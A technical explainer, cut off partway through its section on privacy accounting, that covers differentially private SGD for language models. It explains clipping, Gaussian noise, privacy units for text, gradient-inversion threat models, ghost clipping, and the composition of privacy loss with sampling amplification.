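# Differentially private training with DP-SGD and the reconstruction of training text from gradients

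## Shared gradients, private text and what differential privacy promises

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, trains neural networks while limiting how much any one training example can affect what an observer sees. It caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the sum of the gradients before updating the model. Engineers use it when the training data contain private material, such as messages or medical notes. Its guarantee is a form of differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith defined in 2006 for databases of personal records.

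### Gradients and federated learning

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called its parameters and written together as θ. A language model takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss ℓ(θ, z) measures how badly the model does on a training example z. For a language model, it is usually the average of −ln p over the tokens of the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The value of −ln p is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and rises to 4.6 when p is 0.01.

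The gradient ∇ℓ(θ, z) is a list with one number for each parameter: the rate at which the loss on z rises as that parameter increases. In one step of ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the training program draws a batch B of examples, averages their gradients and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

θ ← θ − η · (1/|B|) · Σ ∇ℓ(θ, z), summed over the examples z in B.

The learning rate η sets the length of each step, and a training run takes many thousands of steps. The gradient of a batch is the average of its examples' gradients, so a batch of one gives the gradient of a single text.

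In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train one model together without sharing their raw data. A server sends out the current parameters, each client computes a gradient on its own text and returns it, and the server averages the gradients and updates the model. In a common variant, each client takes several steps locally and returns the total change in the parameters. In both cases, the client sends out something computed from its text, and researchers have shown that an observer can often reconstruct the training sentences from an unprotected gradient.

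### The definition

Let M be an algorithm that takes a dataset, uses some randomness and releases an output. Two datasets D and D′ are neighbours if they differ in one record. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one record changes the probability of anything an observer might look for in the output by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small slack δ. Smaller values of ε and δ give more protection. If both were zero, the output would not depend on the data at all, and nobody could learn anything from it. The probabilities come from the algorithm's own randomness, not from assumptions about the data, so the guarantee holds for any record, however unusual. It also holds against an observer who already knows every other record.

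The usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/n, where n is the number of records. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, justify this with a worst-case algorithm that, for each record, has probability δ of emitting an output that could occur only if that record were present. An observer would then identify δn people on average. The Gaussian noise in DP-SGD fails more gradually. An output that breaks the bound for one ε still satisfies the bound for a somewhat larger ε.

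"Differ in one record" has more than one meaning. Under add-or-remove, one dataset contains a record that the other lacks. Under replace-one, the datasets are the same size but one record is different. Some systems use a third definition, zero-out, which replaces a record with a blank and behaves much like add-or-remove. The strength of the guarantee at a given ε depends on the definition. If each record is a number between −1 and 1, removing one can shift the sum of all records by at most 1, while replacing a −1 with a 1 shifts it by 2. A replace-one guarantee is therefore about twice as strong as an add-or-remove guarantee with the same ε.

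That greatest possible shift is the sensitivity of the computation. For a function f whose output is a vector, it is

Δ = max ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖ over all neighbours D and D′,

with ‖·‖ for ordinary Euclidean length. The Gaussian mechanism releases f(D) plus independent normal noise of standard deviation s in every coordinate. In its classical form, for ε below 1, it is (ε, δ)-differentially private with

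s = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

For ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives s ≈ 9.7Δ, so the noise in each coordinate is nearly ten times the largest change that one record can make to the whole vector. A pattern shared by thousands of records can still be detectable, because the noise does not grow with the number of records. The formula requires a finite Δ, but a neural network's gradient has no known limit on its length, so DP-SGD clips each example's gradient to a fixed maximum length before adding noise.

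Differential privacy also holds after post-processing. Any computation on the released output has the same ε and δ, as long as it does not use the data again. An attacker therefore cannot weaken the guarantee with a better algorithm or a more powerful computer. If the gradients are differentially private, so are the parameters that the training program computes from them.

### What ε means for an observer's odds

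Suppose an observer wonders whether a particular e-mail was in the training data. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after seeing the output equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of the output's probabilities with and without the e-mail. With δ = 0, that ratio is at most e^ε, so an observer who starts at even odds can reach a belief of at most 1/(1 + e^−ε). *Quantifying identifiability to choose and audit ε in differentially private deep learning* (2021) uses this limit to help practitioners choose ε. At ε = 1 the limit is 73%. At ε = 8, e^ε is 2,981 and the limit is 99.97%. An observer who starts with a 1% belief can reach 2.7% at ε = 1 and 97% at ε = 8.

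When δ is positive, these ceilings can occasionally fail. Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy*, prove a conversion that bounds the probability of failure. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, for instance, a slightly looser factor of e^1.1 (3.0, compared with 2.7 for e^1) holds except with probability at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. In their simulations of the Gaussian mechanism, the bounds on an observer's belief failed several orders of magnitude less often than the theory permits.

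Ponomareva and colleagues call ε ≤ 1 a strong guarantee and ε ≤ 10 a reasonable one for machine learning; above 10, they want other evidence before a model is released. At ε = 8 the bound on an attacker's odds already allows near-certainty, so the bound alone cannot justify calling values between 1 and 10 reasonable. The case for them rests on common practice and on experiments in which real attacks do much worse than the bound allows, so the actual protection at large ε is partly an empirical matter.

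### What counts as one record of text

Differential privacy protects a "record", which has to be defined for each kind of data. In a table of patients, a record may be a row. In text, it could be a sequence of fixed length, a document, or everything one person wrote. DP-SGD in its basic form protects one row of a batch, so the sequence length, which engineers normally pick for speed or model quality, also determines how much text the guarantee covers. The same ε is a weaker guarantee for sequences of 32 tokens than for sequences of 128. *Granularity is crucial when applying differential privacy to text* (2024) compares protecting single sentences of at most 64 to 128 tokens with protecting whole conversations of up to 1,700 tokens in machine translation, and finds the sentence-level protection weaker.

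VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained from scratch with DP-SGD, shows how much this choice matters. *VaultGemma: A Differentially Private Gemma Model* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for sequences of 1,024 tokens. A sequence may hold several short documents or a fragment of a long one. The data pipeline could also sample the same document up to seven times, although for most sources it did so fewer than three times. Repeated sequences count as separate records under the guarantee.

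The guarantee weakens when a text is repeated across records. If a sentence occurs in k records, removing them one at a time takes k steps between neighbouring datasets. Each step can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^ε, so all k can change it by up to e^(kε). With the slack δ included, an (ε, δ) guarantee for one record becomes a (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ) guarantee for a group of k, a property called group privacy. For a text that appeared in seven of VaultGemma's sequences, the formula gives ε = 14 and δ ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁴, and the factor on the odds rises from 7.4 to about 1.2 million. Ponomareva and colleagues give an example with k = 20, in which a guarantee of ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ per example weakens to ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ per user. Guarantees this weak rule out little, although the figures are upper bounds and the true leakage may be far smaller.

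Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma: The world's most capable differentially private LLM* that if a fact occurs in only one training sequence, the model's answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never trained on that sequence. They add that if many sequences contain the fact, the model will in general be able to supply it.

A larger unit of privacy helps with some of this. People often type the same address or private phrase repeatedly, so *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017) treats a user's entire history as one record. But correspondence involves at least two people. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) discusses a collection of e-mails in which each message belongs to its sender. A secret of Alice's may remain exposed if it also appears in messages that other people wrote to her. Attributing every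 message to all its senders and recipients addresses this, but complicates the limit on how many messages each person may contribute.

Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, doubt that any unit of privacy is adequate. In their example, Alice tells Bob about her divorce, and Bob mentions it to Charlie in a conversation she is not part of. Deleting everything Alice wrote, or even every conversation she took part in, leaves the secret in the data. They also point to the Panama Papers, leaked financial documents that about 300 journalists discussed for a year before publication. The material was still sensitive even though it appeared in 300 people's messages, yet group privacy with k = 300 promises practically nothing. They accept that the theorem holds however the records relate to one another, but object that it protects data, and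 a secret is not always confined to one person's data.

### Two kinds of attack, three observers

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker wants the content of a record they do not have. Gradient inversion is reconstruction from a gradient or model update shared during training. Revealing membership can be harmful, for example when every record in the dataset comes from a patient with the same disease. On a social network, everyone can see who takes part, but the messages are private. Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, use the social network example to argue that the two threats call for different amounts of noise. Noise that hides membership also prevents reconstruction, but with less noise an attacker may be able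 to confirm that a known e-mail was present and still be unable to read an unknown one. Training with ε = 8, which permits near-certainty about membership, might therefore still protect a text from reconstruction.

How much an attacker can do also depends on what they can observe. Some attackers see a single client's gradient, which carries information about one person's data before it is combined with other people's. In plain federated learning, the server can see this, and so can anyone who intercepts an unencrypted transmission. Other attackers see the sum of clipped gradients plus noise in every round, or equivalently the model after each round. A federated client that receives the updated model each round comes close to this. Anyone who downloads published parameters sees only the final model.

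The standard analysis of DP-SGD treats the whole series of noisy gradients as the released output, so its guarantee holds even against someone who sees every noisy step. Post-processing extends the same ε to anyone who sees only the final model, though that person usually has a much harder task than ε suggests. Hayes and colleagues attacked image classifiers from both positions, assuming the attacker knew all the training data except one image. The attack on the final model failed at any reasonable privacy setting. The attack on the noisy gradients did better by orders of magnitude once ε was large, but even on simple handwritten digits it began to work well only somewhere between ε = 100 and ε = 1,000. Neither result carries over directly to text. The standard analysis gives no guarantee for a client's own gradient, because it assumes that a trusted party collects the raw data or gradients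 and adds the noise. A client is protected from the server only if noise is added to its gradient, or the gradient is combined with other clients' gradients, before the server can see it.

Most researchers who attack text use ROUGE, a family of scores from research on automatic summaries, to measure how much they recovered. ROUGE-1 counts the single tokens that the recovered and true texts share, in any order. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of tokens that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Each score usually combines the share of recovered tokens that are right with the share of true tokens that the attack found, on a scale from 0 to 100. If the true sentence is "the patient has type two diabetes", an attack that returns all six words in reverse order scores 100 on ROUGE-1 but 17 on ROUGE-L. An attack that returns "the patient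 has type two anaemia" scores 83 on both but gets the diagnosis wrong. A high ROUGE-L means that the attacker can read most of the sentence, but a middling score may mean that the attack recovered either harmless, scattered common words or a name and a diagnosis.

Does the noise that DP-SGD adds prevent an observer who sees one client's gradient, or the noisy update at every step, from recovering the training text?

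## One step of DP-SGD: clipping each example and adding noise

Researchers had added noise to gradient steps before anyone made the method work for deep networks. Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate published a private form of stochastic gradient descent in 2013, and Bassily, Smith and Thakurta analysed another in 2014. Chen, Wu and Hong explain in *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (2020) that such analyses typically assume a known upper limit on the length of any example's gradient, which deep networks lack. Shokri and Shmatikov trained deep networks with noisy updates in 2015, but they counted the privacy loss separately for each parameter. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), Abadi, McMahan and colleagues put that system's total privacy loss at an ε of more than several thousand per participant, on the simple task of recognising handwritten digits.

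Abadi and colleagues clipped each example's gradient to a maximum length, rather than assuming its length was already limited, and devised a tighter way to add up the privacy loss. They rejected the simpler method of training normally and adding noise to the finished parameters, because nobody has a useful bound on how much one example can change those parameters. Noise based on a worst-case estimate would ruin the model.

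### The algorithm

The training program starts with N examples, random parameters θ, a clipping norm C, a noise multiplier σ, a sampling rate q and a learning rate η. The expected batch size is L = qN. Each of the T steps then runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch B by including each of the N examples independently with probability q.
2. For every example z in B, compute its own gradient g(z) = ∇ℓ(θ, z).
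3. Clip each gradient: ḡ(z) = g(z) · min(1, C/‖g(z)‖). A gradient longer than C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction. A shorter one stays as it is.
4. Add the clipped gradients together and add noise drawn from N(0, σ²C²I), which means independent normal noise of standard deviation σC in every coordinate.
5. Divide the result by L.
6. Move θ by −η times the result.

Adam or another optimizer can replace the last line, because it only processes the noisy gradient further.

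The first line draws the batch by Poisson sampling. With 60,000 examples and q = 0.01, the average batch has 600 examples, with a standard deviation of about 24. Over 100 steps, the equivalent of one pass through the data, some examples appear several times and about 37% never appear. This randomness strengthens the privacy guarantee, but many programs instead shuffle the data into equal batches, which requires a different privacy analysis.

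Batches of varying size are awkward for hardware such as Google's TPU chips, which need inputs of a fixed shape. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) set a maximum batch size somewhat above L, drop surplus examples from the rare batch that exceeds it, and pad smaller batches with zero-weight dummy examples. If a batch is too big for memory, the program can process it in pieces and add the noise once, to the complete sum.

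Chua and colleagues also stress that line 5 must divide by the expected batch size rather than the actual one. The actual size depends on whether a particular person's example is in the batch, so dividing by it would let that example rescale everyone else's contribution.

### Why the noise hides one example

Suppose D′ is the dataset D with one more example, z*, and the current parameters and the random draw for all other examples are fixed. Before noise is added, the two sums in line 4 are identical unless the program draws z*, in which case they differ by exactly ḡ(z*), whose length is at most C. The sensitivity of the sum is therefore C under add-or-remove and 2C under replace-one.

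This proof requires each gradient to depend on a single example. Batch normalization, a common component of image networks, violates this requirement because it rescales each example using averages over the whole batch. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) instead uses group normalization, which normalizes each example separately.

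If the program uses every example (q = 1) and releases one noisy sum, an observer who knows D has to decide whether that sum is centred on the true sum for D or on a point at most C away. We can rotate the axes so that the first one runs through both points without changing the noise distribution, because the noise has the same spread in every direction. Every coordinate except the first then has the same distribution in both cases. In the first coordinate, the observer compares two normal distributions with standard deviation σC and means at most C apart. Dividing by σC cancels the clipping norm, so the observer's task is at least as hard as telling N(0, 1) from N(1/σ, 1). This meets the definition of μ-Gaussian differential privacy with μ = 1/σ.

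Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, introduced this definition and proved the general rule that noise of standard deviation Δ/μ gives μ-Gaussian privacy. Their neighbours differ by replacement, which would make μ equal to 2/σ here. They regard μ = 0.5 as reasonably private and μ = 1 as borderline. At μ = 3, an observer can keep both false alarms and misses down to 7%. For a single release under add-or-remove, these values correspond to σ = 2, σ = 1 and σ = 1/3. They also give the exact conversion

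δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. One release with σ = 4 satisfies ε = 1 with δ ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻⁶. With σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, ε is about 4.4.

### A batch of three

Suppose a model has two parameters and is trained with C = 1, σ = 1 and an expected batch size of 3. The third example is an outlier.

| Example | Gradient | Length | Scaled by | Clipped gradient |
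|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.63 | 1 | (0.6, 0.2) |
| 2 | (1.2, 1.6) | 2 | 1/2 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 3 | (−30, 40) | 50 | 1/50 | (−0.6, 0.8) |

The clipped gradients add up to (0.6, 1.8). If the noise is (0.9, −0.4), the noisy sum is (1.5, 1.4) and the noisy average is (0.5, 0.47). With η = 0.1, the parameters move by (−0.05, −0.047).

Without the outlier, the clipped sum would be (1.2, 1.0), a distance of 1 from the sum with it, (0.6, 1.8). Adding noise of standard deviation 1 to each coordinate makes that difference hard to detect. The unclipped sums with and without the outlier are (−28.2, 41.8) and (1.8, 1.8), which are 50 apart, so the same noise would be too small to hide the difference.

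Ordinary training programs often clip too, to keep learning stable, but they usually average the gradients first and clip only the average. This takes less computation but does little for privacy. In the example, the unclipped average is (−9.4, 13.9), which clips to (−0.56, 0.83). Without the outlier, the average is (0.6, 0.6), which is short enough to need no clipping. The outlier therefore moves the result by 1.2, whereas clipping each gradient separately would have limited the movement to C/L = 0.33. In the worst case, one huge gradient can reverse the average's direction, which moves the clipped average by 2C however large the batch is. For an expected batch of 1,000, a program that clipped only the average would need 2,000 times as much noise as one that clipped each gradient to give the same guarantee.

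### Noise on the sum and noise on the average

Line 5 divides both the gradients and the noise by L, so noise of standard deviation σC on each coordinate of the sum becomes noise of standard deviation σC/L on each coordinate of the average. With σ = 1, C = 1 and L = 1,000, the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.001. The protection is the same because the most that one example can change the result also falls, from C for the sum to C/L for the average.

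We can therefore infer little about privacy from a noise level without knowing the clipping bound C and the batch size. If a program adds noise of 0.001 per coordinate to an average of gradients clipped at 0.1, then an expected batch of 512 gives σ = 0.001 × 512/0.1 = 5.12. Adding the same noise to the gradient of a single text, also clipped at 0.1, gives σ = 0.01, which provides practically no protection.

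De and colleagues use another convention, dividing both the clipped gradients and the noise by C. Each example then contributes a vector of length at most 1, the noise on the average has standard deviation σ/L, and the learning rate absorbs the factor of C. This rescaling does not change the privacy guarantee.

### The bias from clipping

The noise averages to zero, but clipping introduces a systematic error. Chen and colleagues give an example with one parameter x and three data points, −3, −3 and 9, where the loss on each point a is ½(x − a)². The average loss is lowest at x = 1, where the three gradients, 4, 4 and −8, cancel. Clipping with C = 1 changes them to 1, 1 and −1, which average to 1/3, so training moves x down from its best value. x settles at −2.5, close to the two points at −3. In a second example, with points at −3 and 3, the clipped gradients cancel everywhere between −2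 and 2, so training can stop anywhere in that range.

Clipping reduces the influence of examples with large gradients, which tend to be those the model predicts badly. In text, these may well be examples that contain rare phrasings or are written in minority languages.

The harm from clipping depends on the shape of the gradient distribution. Chen and colleagues prove that if the gradients scatter symmetrically around their average, the clipped gradient still points on average in a direction that reduces the loss, even if the program clips almost every example. They projected gradients from private training on two real datasets onto random planes and found that the scatter soon became roughly symmetric. However, *DP-SGD with weight clipping* (2023) reports that on two small datasets, the gap between the clipped and the true average gradient grew during training, and the model settled away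 from the true optimum. The two findings are compatible because a roughly correct direction is enough for most of training, but near the optimum the true average gradient is small, so even a modest error matters.

Adjusting C during training does not remove the bias. *On the Convergence of DP-SGD with Adaptive Clipping* (2024) describes a one-parameter problem in which a program that always clips the longer half of the gradients settles away from the minimum. Chen and colleagues show that adding random noise to each gradient before clipping reduces the bias for any distribution, but makes the update noisier. Another remedy is error feedback, which corrects later steps for what clipping removed from earlier ones. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) presents a method of this kind for private distributed training, with a proof that it converges, but describes the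 behaviour of ordinary DP-SGD under clipping bias as still poorly understood.

### Choosing C, the learning rate and the batch size

A large C clips little but requires more noise, because the noise is proportional to C. A small C does the reverse. Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, work out the best compromise for a single step. Let G be the sum of the original gradients that exceed C, and let U be the sum of the same gradients after scaling each to length 1. Clipping replaces G with C·U, so with d parameters the expected squared error of the noisy sum is

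‖G − C·U‖² + σ²C²d.

Setting the derivative with respect to C to zero gives C = (U·G)/(‖U‖² + σ²d). In the batch of three, the best C is 16.7 when σ = 1 and 1.9 when σ = 4. For a given set of gradients, the best C decreases as σ increases.

In their experiments, however, the best C was often larger at stricter privacy levels. This happened, for example, when they fine-tuned a small image model on photographs of scenes. Their explanation is that under heavy noise, more examples remain hard for the model and keep long gradients, and a small C gives those examples too little weight.

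Other advice on C also conflicts, and no single value seems to carry over from one task to another. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients. Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, got their best language models with a C so small that they clipped nearly every gradient. Rehn and colleagues found that a large C worked better when they updated all the parameters of their image models.

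Once C is smaller than every gradient in the batch, lowering it further changes nothing that the learning rate cannot undo. Every clipped gradient then has length exactly C, and the update is

η · C · (sum of unit vectors + noise of standard deviation σ)/L.

When C is smaller than every gradient's norm, only the product ηC matters, so halving C and doubling η gives the same step, with the same ratio of noise to signal. *Automatic Clipping* (2022) builds on this by normalizing every gradient, which removes the need to choose C. Raising C above the largest gradient norm only adds noise.

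Larger batches reduce the noise on the average gradient, σC/L, but they also raise the sampling rate q, which uses up privacy faster, so σ has to rise to keep ε the same. Li and colleagues combine the two effects in an effective noise multiplier, σ/q. With the number of steps fixed, this multiplier falls as batches grow, and larger batches almost always gave them better models. With the number of passes through the data fixed, larger batches also mean fewer steps. When they fine-tuned GPT-2 with a fixed number of passes, large batches and a large learning rate worked best, whereas ordinary fine-tuning uses small values of both. Rehn and colleagues also fixed the number of passes and found that moderate batches could beat very large ones on hard tasks, because the model needed more steps.

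### Clipping without storing every gradient

An ordinary training program runs the batch through the network, works backwards from the loss, and obtains the summed gradient directly, without computing a gradient for each example. Line 2 of DP-SGD seems to need a separate gradient for each example. The smallest GPT-2 model has about 125 million parameters, so at four bytes per parameter, one gradient takes 0.5 gigabytes, and the gradients for a batch of 1,024 would take about 500 gigabytes. Processing a few examples at a time saves memory but is slow.

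Ghost clipping, which Li and colleagues developed for language models from earlier work by Goodfellow and by Lee and Kifer, exploits the fact that clipping needs only the length of each gradient. Consider a layer that multiplies the vector a_j for each token j by a weight matrix W. Working backwards, the program already computes a vector b_j, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output at that token. The text's gradient for W is the sum of the products b_j a_jᵀ over its tokens, a matrix as large as W, but its squared length is

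Σ_j Σ_k (a_j · a_k)(b_j · b_k).

For a text of t tokens, the program computes the squared length of each layer's gradient from two t × t tables of dot products instead of the full matrix. It adds up the squared lengths across layers, takes the square root, and computes the scaling factor c = min(1, C/‖g(z)‖) for each text. It then runs a second backward pass on the sum of the losses weighted by these factors. The gradient of a weighted sum of losses is the weighted sum of their gradients, so this pass yields the sum of clipped gradients directly.

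Ghost clipping requires one extra backward pass per batch. In tests by Li and colleagues, it used about a third of the memory of Opacus, a standard library that stored every gradient, and only slightly more than ordinary training. With Opacus, they could not train the large version of GPT-2 on a 24-gigabyte graphics card even one example at a time. The memory savings shrink for long texts and small layers, where the t × t tables can be larger than the gradient.

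Adding up squared lengths layer by layer works only if the layers have separate parameters. Many language models don't meet this condition because they use one matrix both to read input tokens and to predict output tokens, as *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) points out. The gradient of the shared matrix is a sum of two parts, u + v, so its squared length is ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² + 2u·v. A program that omits the last term can underestimate the length by a factor of up to √2. It would then let through gradients longer than C, making the real privacy loss higher than reported. *Delving into Differentially Private Transformer* (2024) gives a formula, called phantom clipping, that computes the missing term without storing the gradient.

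### Noise far longer than the gradient

The noise added to the sum has variance σ²C² in each of its d coordinates, so its length is close to σC√d. For GPT-2 with 125 million parameters and σ = 1, that is about 11,200C. Dividing by an expected batch size of 1,024 reduces it to about 10.9C. The average of the clipped gradients is normally no longer than about C, so the noise is at least ten times as long. Because of this, many researchers expected DP-SGD to fail on large models, and some looked for ways to update fewer parameters.

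Training can still work because the noise spreads over all d directions, while the gradient points in one. Along the gradient, the noise has a standard deviation of only σC/L, about 0.001C in this example, so a step reliably makes progress in that direction. Noise from different steps also partly cancels. Over 1,000 steps, the accumulated noise grows by a factor of √1,000 ≈ 32, to about 345C, while a gradient of length C that kept a steady direction would move the parameters 1,000C.

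The remaining noise pushes the parameters sideways. To second order, it raises the expected loss in each step by

½ · η² · (σC/L)² · (sum of the loss's curvatures over all d directions).

Directions in which the loss is nearly flat add almost nothing to that sum. If the loss curves strongly in only a few thousand of the millions of directions, the harm depends almost entirely on those few thousand. This makes it possible for large models to tolerate the noise but does not guarantee it. In experiments, Li and colleagues found that larger pretrained language models did better after private fine-tuning than smaller ones at the same ε, even though they had tuned the training settings on the smallest model. De and colleagues also got good results from large image networks.

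The length of the noise vector is equally poor evidence of privacy. An observer who suspects that a particular text was in the batch, and knows the other examples, can subtract their clipped gradients and measure the remainder along the direction of the suspected text's gradient. If the text was there and its gradient was at least C long, the signal is C and the noise has standard deviation σC, however many parameters the model has. *The Last Iterate Advantage* (Steinke, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reduction to a single direction to analyse the privacy of a final model under a simplified, linear loss. An observer who does not know the text does not know this direction either, and has to search for it among all d dimensions of the noise.

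## Adding up the privacy loss over a training run

A training run releases thousands of noisy updates, and an observer can combine the evidence from all of them. A privacy accountant is a method that computes the total (ε, δ) of a run from the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q and the number of steps T. For the same run, one accountant may give an ε several hundred times larger than another, even though the actual leakage is the same.

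In *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Bu, Dong and colleagues (2019) report a training run small enough to work through with every accounting method. They trained a network on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, with an expected batch size of 256, σ = 1.3 and 15 passes through the data. The sampling rate is q = 256/60,000 ≈ 0.00427, the number of steps is T = 15/q ≈ 3,516, and they set δ = 10⁻⁵. Since ε depends only on σ, q, T and δ, a run on 60,000 short texts with the same settings would have the same ε.

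### The privacy loss of one outcome

Let D be a dataset without the example z*, and D′ the same dataset with it. The privacy loss of an outcome o is

L(o) = ln(p′(o)/p(o)),

where p′(o) and p(o) are the probability densities of o under D′ and D. By Bayes' theorem, seeing o adds exactly L(o) to the logarithm of the observer's odds that z* was in the data. A loss of 0.7 doubles the odds, and a loss of −0.7 halves them. The outcome is random, so the loss is random too.

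For a noisy sum over the whole dataset, the observer has to distinguish N(0, σ²) from N(1, σ²), measured in units of C along the direction of z*'s gradient. A measurement of t gives a loss of (2t − 1)/(2σ²). With σ = 1.3, the loss is 0.30 at t = 1, the centre of the distribution when z* is present, and 2.6 at t = 4.9, three standard deviations higher. The loss has no upper limit, which is why Gaussian noise always needs a positive δ.

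Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, give the exact link between the loss and the guarantee:

δ(ε) = E[max(0, 1 − e^(ε−L))],

with the average taken over outcomes when z* is present. An outcome with a loss below ε adds nothing to δ, one slightly above ε adds a little, and one far above ε adds almost its whole probability. The definition of differential privacy also covers the opposite case, with D and D′ exchanged, and δ must be the larger of the two values. Every mechanism therefore has a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs.

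Losses add over steps. The probability of a series of outcomes o₁, …, o_T is the product of the probabilities of each outcome given the earlier ones. The ratio for the whole series is then a product of T ratios, and its logarithm is the sum

L = L₁ + L₂ + … + L_T.

Each gradient in DP-SGD depends on the parameters that earlier noisy steps produced, but the privacy limit on a single step holds whatever those parameters are. A privacy accountant can therefore treat the privacy losses from the T steps as independent draws from the worst-case distribution for one step.

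### Why the simple composition rules fail

The oldest way to combine steps uses a single (ε, δ) pair for each. Under basic composition, T steps that are each (ε, δ)-differentially private are together (Tε, Tδ)-differentially private. This allows for the possibility that every step has its largest permitted loss and that all the losses point the same way. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan improved on it in 2010 with advanced composition, which gives a total slack of Tδ + δ′ and a total ε of

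ε√(2T ln(1/δ′)) + Tε(e^ε − 1).

The first term grows only with √T because positive and negative losses partly cancel. The second term bounds their expected total. When each step has ε = 1/√T, basic composition gives a total of √T, while advanced composition gives a total that does not grow with T.

Neither basic nor advanced composition gives a useful answer for the MNIST run. Dividing δ = 10⁻⁵ among 3,516 steps leaves 2.8 × 10⁻⁹ for each. At that δ, one step has ε ≈ 0.16, even after accounting for batch sampling. Basic composition gives a total ε of about 550. Advanced composition gives about 165 if half of δ goes to the steps and half to δ′. That rule works well only when each step's ε is no more than about 1/√T, which is 0.017 here, and the actual ε is about ten times that.

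The loss in a typical step of this run is about 0.004. A loss of 0.16 or more occurs only about once in ten million steps, yet both rules count every step as a loss of 0.16. Mironov (2017) points out in *Rényi Differential Privacy* that choosing one pair from the curve of a Gaussian mechanism discards information about how the mechanism behaves. A better rule for combining pairs cannot restore that information. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath found the optimal rule for repeating one pair, and Murtagh and Vadhan showed that computing the exact answer for differing pairs is #P-complete, which researchers believe makes it intractable. *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) notes that tight accounting needs the slack for every ε at once. The methods that work for deep learning all track more than one point on the curve.

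### Amplification by sampling

With q = 0.00427, the example z* enters one batch in 234 on average. In the other steps, the output has the same distribution whether or not z* is in the dataset, so those steps leak nothing about it. The observer does not know which steps those are. A measurement that looks as if z* contributed to it might be ordinary noise, and before the observer sees the measurement, the odds are 233 to 1 that z* was not in the batch.

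Two distributions describe a sampled step, again in units of C:

without z*: N(0, σ²)

with z*: (1 − q)·N(0, σ²) + q·N(1, σ²).

The second distribution is a mixture of two Gaussians, the shifted one with probability q and the unshifted one otherwise. Mironov, Talwar and Zhang (2019), in *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism*, prove that this one-dimensional pair is the worst case for a step in any number of dimensions. They first fix the random draw of all the other examples, which reduces the comparison to one coordinate, as in the case without sampling. Averaging over those draws cannot make the two datasets easier to distinguish than they are under the worst single draw. A gradient shorter than C is no worse either, because adding more noise to the full-length case produces an equivalent one.

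Koskela, Jälkö and Honkela (2019), in *Computing Tight Differential Privacy Guarantees Using FFT*, write the loss of a sampled step as

L(t) = ln(1 − q + q·e^((2t−1)/(2σ²))).

In the MNIST run, sampling reduces the loss at t = 1 from 0.30 to 0.0015, and the loss at t = 4.9 from 2.6 to 0.052. The loss cannot fall below ln(1 − q) ≈ −0.0043. Even a measurement that clearly shows z* was absent from the batch is weak evidence that it was absent from the dataset, because most batches would not contain it even if it were in the dataset. The loss still has no upper limit, so its distribution has a long upper tail of rare, large losses.

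There is a corresponding rule for a single pair. If a computation is (ε₀, δ₀)-differentially private, running it on a Poisson sample gives

ε = ln(1 + q(e^(ε₀) − 1)) and δ = qδ₀.

For small ε₀ this is roughly qε₀. The average loss falls faster than that, with the square of q. To see why, write r for the ratio of the shifted density to the unshifted one. The ratio for the sampled step is 1 + q(r − 1). When z* is absent, r has an average of 1 and a variance of e^(1/σ²) − 1. Expanding the logarithm for small q shows that when z* is present, the loss has

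average ≈ ½q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1) and variance ≈ q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1).

Over T steps, the mean and variance of the privacy loss are both multiplied by T. Halving the batch size with the number of passes fixed doubles T but divides the variance from each step by four, so the total variance halves. The drawback is that the average gradient of a smaller batch is noisier.

### The moments accountant and Rényi differential privacy

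Abadi and colleagues introduced the moments accountant in 2016 together with DP-SGD. It describes the loss of a step by the function

K(λ) = ln E[e^(λL)],

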